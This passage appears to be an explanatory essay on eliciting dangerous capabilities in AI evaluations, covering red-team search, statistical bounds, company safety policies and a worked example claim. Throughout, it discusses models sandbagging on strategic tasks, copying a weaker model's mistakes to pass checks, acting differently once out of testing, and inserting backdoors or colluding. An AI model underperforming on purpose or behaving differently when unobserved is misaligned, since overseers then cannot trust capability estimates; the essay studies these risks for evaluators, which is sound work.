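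Finally, the developer extrapolates from the exercises to attacks on real infrastructure. This inference is only as good as the resemblance between the two. The developer can test the resemblance by having people forecast how the model will do in conditions they have not yet tried, and then testing the model in those conditions.

The template treats every claim as simply true or false, but suggests that developers could give each a probability. In an invented example, an argument depends on seven claims:

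- the threat models cover the serious routes to harm
- the exercises resemble real attacks
- the thresholds are in the right place
- the set-ups match how an attacker would use the model
- the results contain no errors
- the evaluators searched hard enough
- the model was not sandbagging

If each of the seven claims has a 95% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all seven are true is about 70%. If they are not independent, that chance can be anywhere from 65% to 95%. The records of a failed search support the fifth claim and help support the sixth, but the others need separate evidence. If any claim were false, the developer would no longer have shown that the model is safe, though this would not mean the model is dangerous.

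### What people could extract and what the model might do

In an essay for Redwood Research on elicitation and risk, Josh Clymer distinguishes two things a developer may want to bound. Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most dangerous performance a person could get by modifying the model or working with it. Generalisation-bounding elicitation estimates how dangerously the model might act by itself if something it encounters in use unlocks behaviour it did not show in testing.

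Suppose a red team spends three months trying to make a company's coding assistant write attack programs and fails. This is evidence about what customers could get from the assistant. It is much weaker evidence about whether the assistant would insert backdoors into the company's own software once it is at work there, because the assistant might behave differently when it recognises that it is no longer in a test.

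The developer sets an upper limit on what people could do with the model by comparing the red team with the adversary. This comparison can remain valid over time when the adversary is a lone terrorist, because the red team can read the same new research. But no red team can match the whole machine-learning research community, so Redwood Research recommends that developers forecast improvements in elicitation as well as repeat the tests.

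Developers could compare their own red teams with outsiders. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic plans to improve its internal red team until the team finds potential jailbreaks better than the combined participants in its bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report weaknesses. If outsiders report 20 jailbreaks and the red team had already found 12 independently, its hit rate on that set is 60%. Its hit rate for all jailbreaks is probably lower, because both groups tend to find the easy ones. Bug-bounty participants are also only a small part of the research community.

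Bounding what the model might do by itself is harder because there is no human adversary to compare with. The developer needs a stand-in for the model at its worst, such as a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow requests without refusing. The developer then lists the reasons this version might still underperform and argues that its training would have removed most of them. An aversion to harmful tasks will probably show up in any training that includes a few such tasks, so training can correct it. But a model that sandbags only on a few strategically important tasks might never do so during ordinary training, in which case that training would not correct it.

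Fine-tuning the model on dangerous tasks has a similar weakness. Redwood Research imagines a developer who trains on a random five of ten such tasks and tests on the other five. Suppose the model sandbags only on the task that involves colluding with other AI systems. If that task is in the test half, training never corrects the sandbagging and the model scores low on it. If it is in the training half, training may correct the sandbagging, but the test no longer measures collusion. Either way, the developer can't tell from the test score how well the model colludes.

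A model might also recognise that it did not write the demonstrations it is training on. It could then imitate them well during training and return to poor work when it writes on its own. To prevent this, the essay proposes building demonstrations from the model's own text, with people taking over at irregular points so that the model can't predict whose words come next.

Clymer worries more about ordinary failures. People may demonstrate a method that suits them better than it suits the model. In one benchmark of research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as humans did. If the agents do well partly because they check so often, training them to work like people could make them worse. Developers can practise on control models with known hidden capabilities, but such a test measures recovery only up to a level of performance that researchers can already bring out.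 Nobody can build a control model for a capability that no method brings out.

For a claim about misuse, the developer mainly needs to establish a limit on what people can elicit from the model. An adversary also has to overcome sandbagging, so if a stronger red team can't elicit the capability, the adversary probably can't either. The same failed search is much weaker evidence that the model will not cause harm by itself.

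### Margins, trends and easier tasks

A developer can strengthen an inability argument with evidence from outside the search, such as what they filtered out of the training data. Other common additions are a safety margin, a trend across models, and the model's failure on easier tasks.

A safety margin allows for an elicitation gap of limited size, so the developer has to estimate how large the gap might be. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), since replaced, promised headroom for improvements that someone might make in the months after a test, either with the company's fine-tuning products or after stealing the model, but said these effects were very difficult to estimate. An earlier version mentioned a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that its tests in one subject had not been designed to establish this buffer and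 that its methods could not give confident predictions of this kind. It relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

A sixfold buffer may not be enough. If the buffer refers to training compute, it would cover an elicitation improvement equivalent to five times as much compute, the bottom of UK AISI's range, but not one equivalent to twenty times as much, the top. A margin also shrinks as models improve. A developer who sets an alarm at 35% for a danger threshold of 50% can use the margin only while their models score below 35%.

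Score trends across models help evaluators detect sandbagging. Suppose three models of increasing size score 10%, 20% and 30%, and the next one scores 22% when the trend predicts about 40%. The drop suggests that something is suppressing the new model's performance. Redwood Research thinks that the first models to sandbag might struggle to keep their scores on a smooth curve, but notes that many capabilities grow unpredictably even without sandbagging.

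A smooth trend is less informative about poor tools. If a bad harness halves every score, four models that could reach 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% will score 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The scores still rise smoothly, but the largest model can do twice as well as its score indicates.

The pattern of a model's scores can also suggest sandbagging. Models usually do worse on harder problems, so it is suspicious if a model solves hard problems but fails easy ones in the same subject. A model that underperformed on only a few tasks would stand out, and if it underperformed on many, engineers would try to improve it at all of them. But this check failed in the blind test of sandbagging models, where Cedar had learned to copy the mistakes of a real weaker model.

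Failure on easier tasks is often the strongest evidence an evaluator can add to a failed search. If an attack can succeed only when the model finds a vulnerability, the model's chance of completing the attack can't exceed its chance of finding one. Anthropic applied this reasoning to the automation of AI research in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It would accept that a model was below both of its thresholds if the model could not independently do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours.

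A failure on easier tasks is still a failed search, but it leaves the evaluator more room for error. If a model completes 5% of two-hour tasks, the elicitation would have to be very poor for the model to be capable of replacing a researcher. This reasoning fails if the dangerous capability doesn't require the easier task. An adversary can buy a vulnerability and leave the model to do the rest, and a model may be bad at something people find easy but good at something they find hard. The reasoning also no longer applies once models pass the easier test. Anthropic planned to start testing at that point for the full research thresholds, which are harder to rule out.

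The evaluator should also decide in advance when she may stop searching, or she may be tempted to stop as soon as the search looks respectable, particularly if a release date is near. She could commit to a fixed number of random trials, followed by expert work until two weeks pass without a noticeable gain. Fixing the number of trials makes the statistical bound easy to calculate. She can always search for longer, because more trials can only raise the best score found and make the model harder to clear.

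A stopping rule guarantees a certain amount of work, but it may be the wrong work. An evaluator could complete every planned trial with a harness that discards the model's reasoning. A calendar deadline is worse because it ends the search regardless of what the evaluator has achieved. In 2024 Anthropic completed a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline because its teams were still refining their elicitation. It then extended the testing interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work.

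### What the rules require

The European Union has the most explicit elicitation duty among the rules considered here, set out in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the code must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods and minimize under-elicitation and deception by the model. Their methods must match the abilities of likely misusers and the way the company expects people to use the model. Examples of such methods include changes to running time, scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and prompts.

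Companies don't have to follow the code. As the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, they may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the rules took effect.

"State of the art" is a sensible standard for methods because it rises as methods improve. But the summary of it sets no number of trials and no minimum success rate on control models, so a company could use the best known methods and still stop after five configurations. Public reporting has a similar gap. The Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers disclosed, and noted that Anthropic reported flexible token limits in hacking tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and success within five attempts in some weapons-related tests. Readers can learn from such entries which settings the developer varied,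 but not how often the same procedure would find a capability the model has.

Anthropic's policy has become less specific about elicitation. The table compares version 2.2 with version 3.4, which the company issued in July 2026 after rewriting the policy in February.

| Question | Version 2.2 (2025) | Version 3.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What should the developer show? | The model is unlikely to reach a danger threshold unless widely accessible methods advance surprisingly | A strong argument that access to the model, or theft of its weights, will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely |
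| How hard should it search? | Hard enough to draw conclusions about realistic attackers, on models without safety training | No separate standard; regular Risk Reports describe the tests and their results |
| When does it look again? | After a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms), or six months of new elicitation methods | Every three to six months, and when it releases a significantly more capable model |
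| What if it cannot show this? | It acts as though the model has crossed the threshold | It assesses the remaining risk and explains whether the benefits justify it |

The first entry for version 3.4 is an industry-wide recommendation that Anthropic says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. The company also says it can't yet specify in advance which tests will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. One advantage of the new approach is that the developer can also argue from safeguards when a model is too capable for an inability argument. But without a stated elicitation standard, a weak search is harder for outsiders to spot. The new policy partly makes up for this by requiring outside review when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information.

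A written standard doesn't guarantee a good search either. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or having the model reason before answering. It thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low, and said it had begun to track such gaps.

OpenAI carried out an unusually direct search before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers acted as the adversary and tried to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and hacking by fine-tuning it. For biology, they gave the model web browsing and used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating a threat. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag exercises. The fine-tuned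 model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had rated below its High danger level in both subjects. The results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

This is much better evidence than a test of the unmodified model, because anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune them. But the comparison with o3 is only as reliable as o3's own rating, which also depends on tests that did not find enough capability. If OpenAI under-elicited o3, a model could score below it and still be dangerous. The search also reflects what one company could do in 2025, but copies of the weights will remain available as methods improve.

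### When the developer cannot rule a capability out

A failed search can leave a developer with no proof that a capability is present and no convincing argument that it is absent. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic would then act as though the model had crossed the threshold and upgrade its safeguards. It expected that it might do this for a substantial period while a model was not demonstrably close to the threshold. A developer following this precautionary rule can protect the public without first establishing an upper bound on the model's capability, and needs one only to avoid upgrading its safeguards.

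In February 2026, Anthropic took a position between certification and precaution on Claude Opus 4.6. It determined that the model had not crossed its threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work. But it also said that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like", as it had noted in the system cards (its reports on testing each model) for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage people's work, although the policy required one only for models over the threshold.

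Precaution is attractive when a dangerous release would do far more harm than unnecessary safeguards, and Kaur's loss ratio is based on this comparison. But the developer must still show that more dangerous capabilities are absent. Under version 2.2, a developer who adopted the stronger safeguards also had to confirm that the model did not need the next level up, which required another search that found nothing. For open-weight models, the main precaution is to withhold the weights, since the developer can't add safeguards to copies that other people already hold.

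Saying that a dangerous capability cannot be ruled out does not mean the model probably has it. A developer with weak tests may be unable to rule out a capability in a weak model, even though a developer with excellent tests might rule it out in a much stronger one. Anyone relying on this statement needs to know whether the doubt comes from high scores or from a poor search.

### A worked claim

In an invented example, customers can use a model only through the developer's servers. The evaluator wants to know whether a lone customer with $5,000 could use it for network attacks. She tests a version without refusal training. She first tries 750 randomly chosen configurations, and then two engineers spend a week improving the best ones by hand. They finish on 30 September 2026 without reaching the threshold.

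| Part of the claim | What the evaluator states |
|---|---|
| Threshold | The model is dangerous if it completes 50% of the attack tasks. Any measured score of 35% or more counts as an alarm |
| Adversary's budget | An ordinary account and $5,000, enough to try 25 configurations at $200 each; no access to the weights |
| Searched | Prompts, three scaffolds, tools, sampling settings, and running time up to 25 million tokens per task |
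| Not searched | Fine-tuning, longer runs, other scaffolds, and combinations with other models |
| Positive control | The engineers found the capability in 18 of 20 control models, so their success rate on such models is probably at least 72% |
| Statistical bound | With 95% confidence, 25 random configurations from the same space have less than a 10% chance of including a dangerous one |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027, or sooner if the developer changes the model or a new method raises a similar model's score by 15 points |

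The evaluator may therefore claim that, until the end of March 2027, a customer who picks 25 configurations at random from the range she searched is unlikely to find one that makes the model dangerous. She may add that her engineers also failed to find one, using a method that usually works on the controls, but she may not claim that the model lacks the capability.

The statistical bound is expensive. To be 95% confident that an adversary who searches at random has less than a 10% chance of success, an evaluator needs about 28 times as many trials as the adversary can afford. Her 750 trials cost $150,000, thirty times the adversary's budget. The 15-point margin also keeps misses rare here. If she scores each configuration on 40 tasks, one with a true success rate of 50% will score below the 35% alarm only about 2% of the time. Allowing for such misses raises the bound on the adversary's chance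 from 9.5% to 9.7%.

A real customer may choose configurations more cleverly than at random, so the claim also includes the engineers' week of work. Suppose the evaluator initially thought there was a 50% chance that the capability was within reach, and the method never raises false alarms. The engineers' failure then lowers that probability to 9% if their success rate on the controls was 90%, or to 22% if it was 72%. Both figures assume that the new model would be as easy to elicit as the controls. The evaluator can also state how much skill and equipment the search took, as chip laboratories do in their effort ratings.

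The claim is weakest on running time. At $5 for 25 million tokens, the customer could spend all $5,000 on a single run of 25 billion tokens, a thousand times her limit. For $2,000, she could run ten attempts of 1 billion tokens each. If all ten failed, she could say with 95% confidence that the success rate at that length was below 26%, at least on tasks like those she tried. If she can't afford that, she has to narrow the claim to a customer who stops at 25 million tokens per task.
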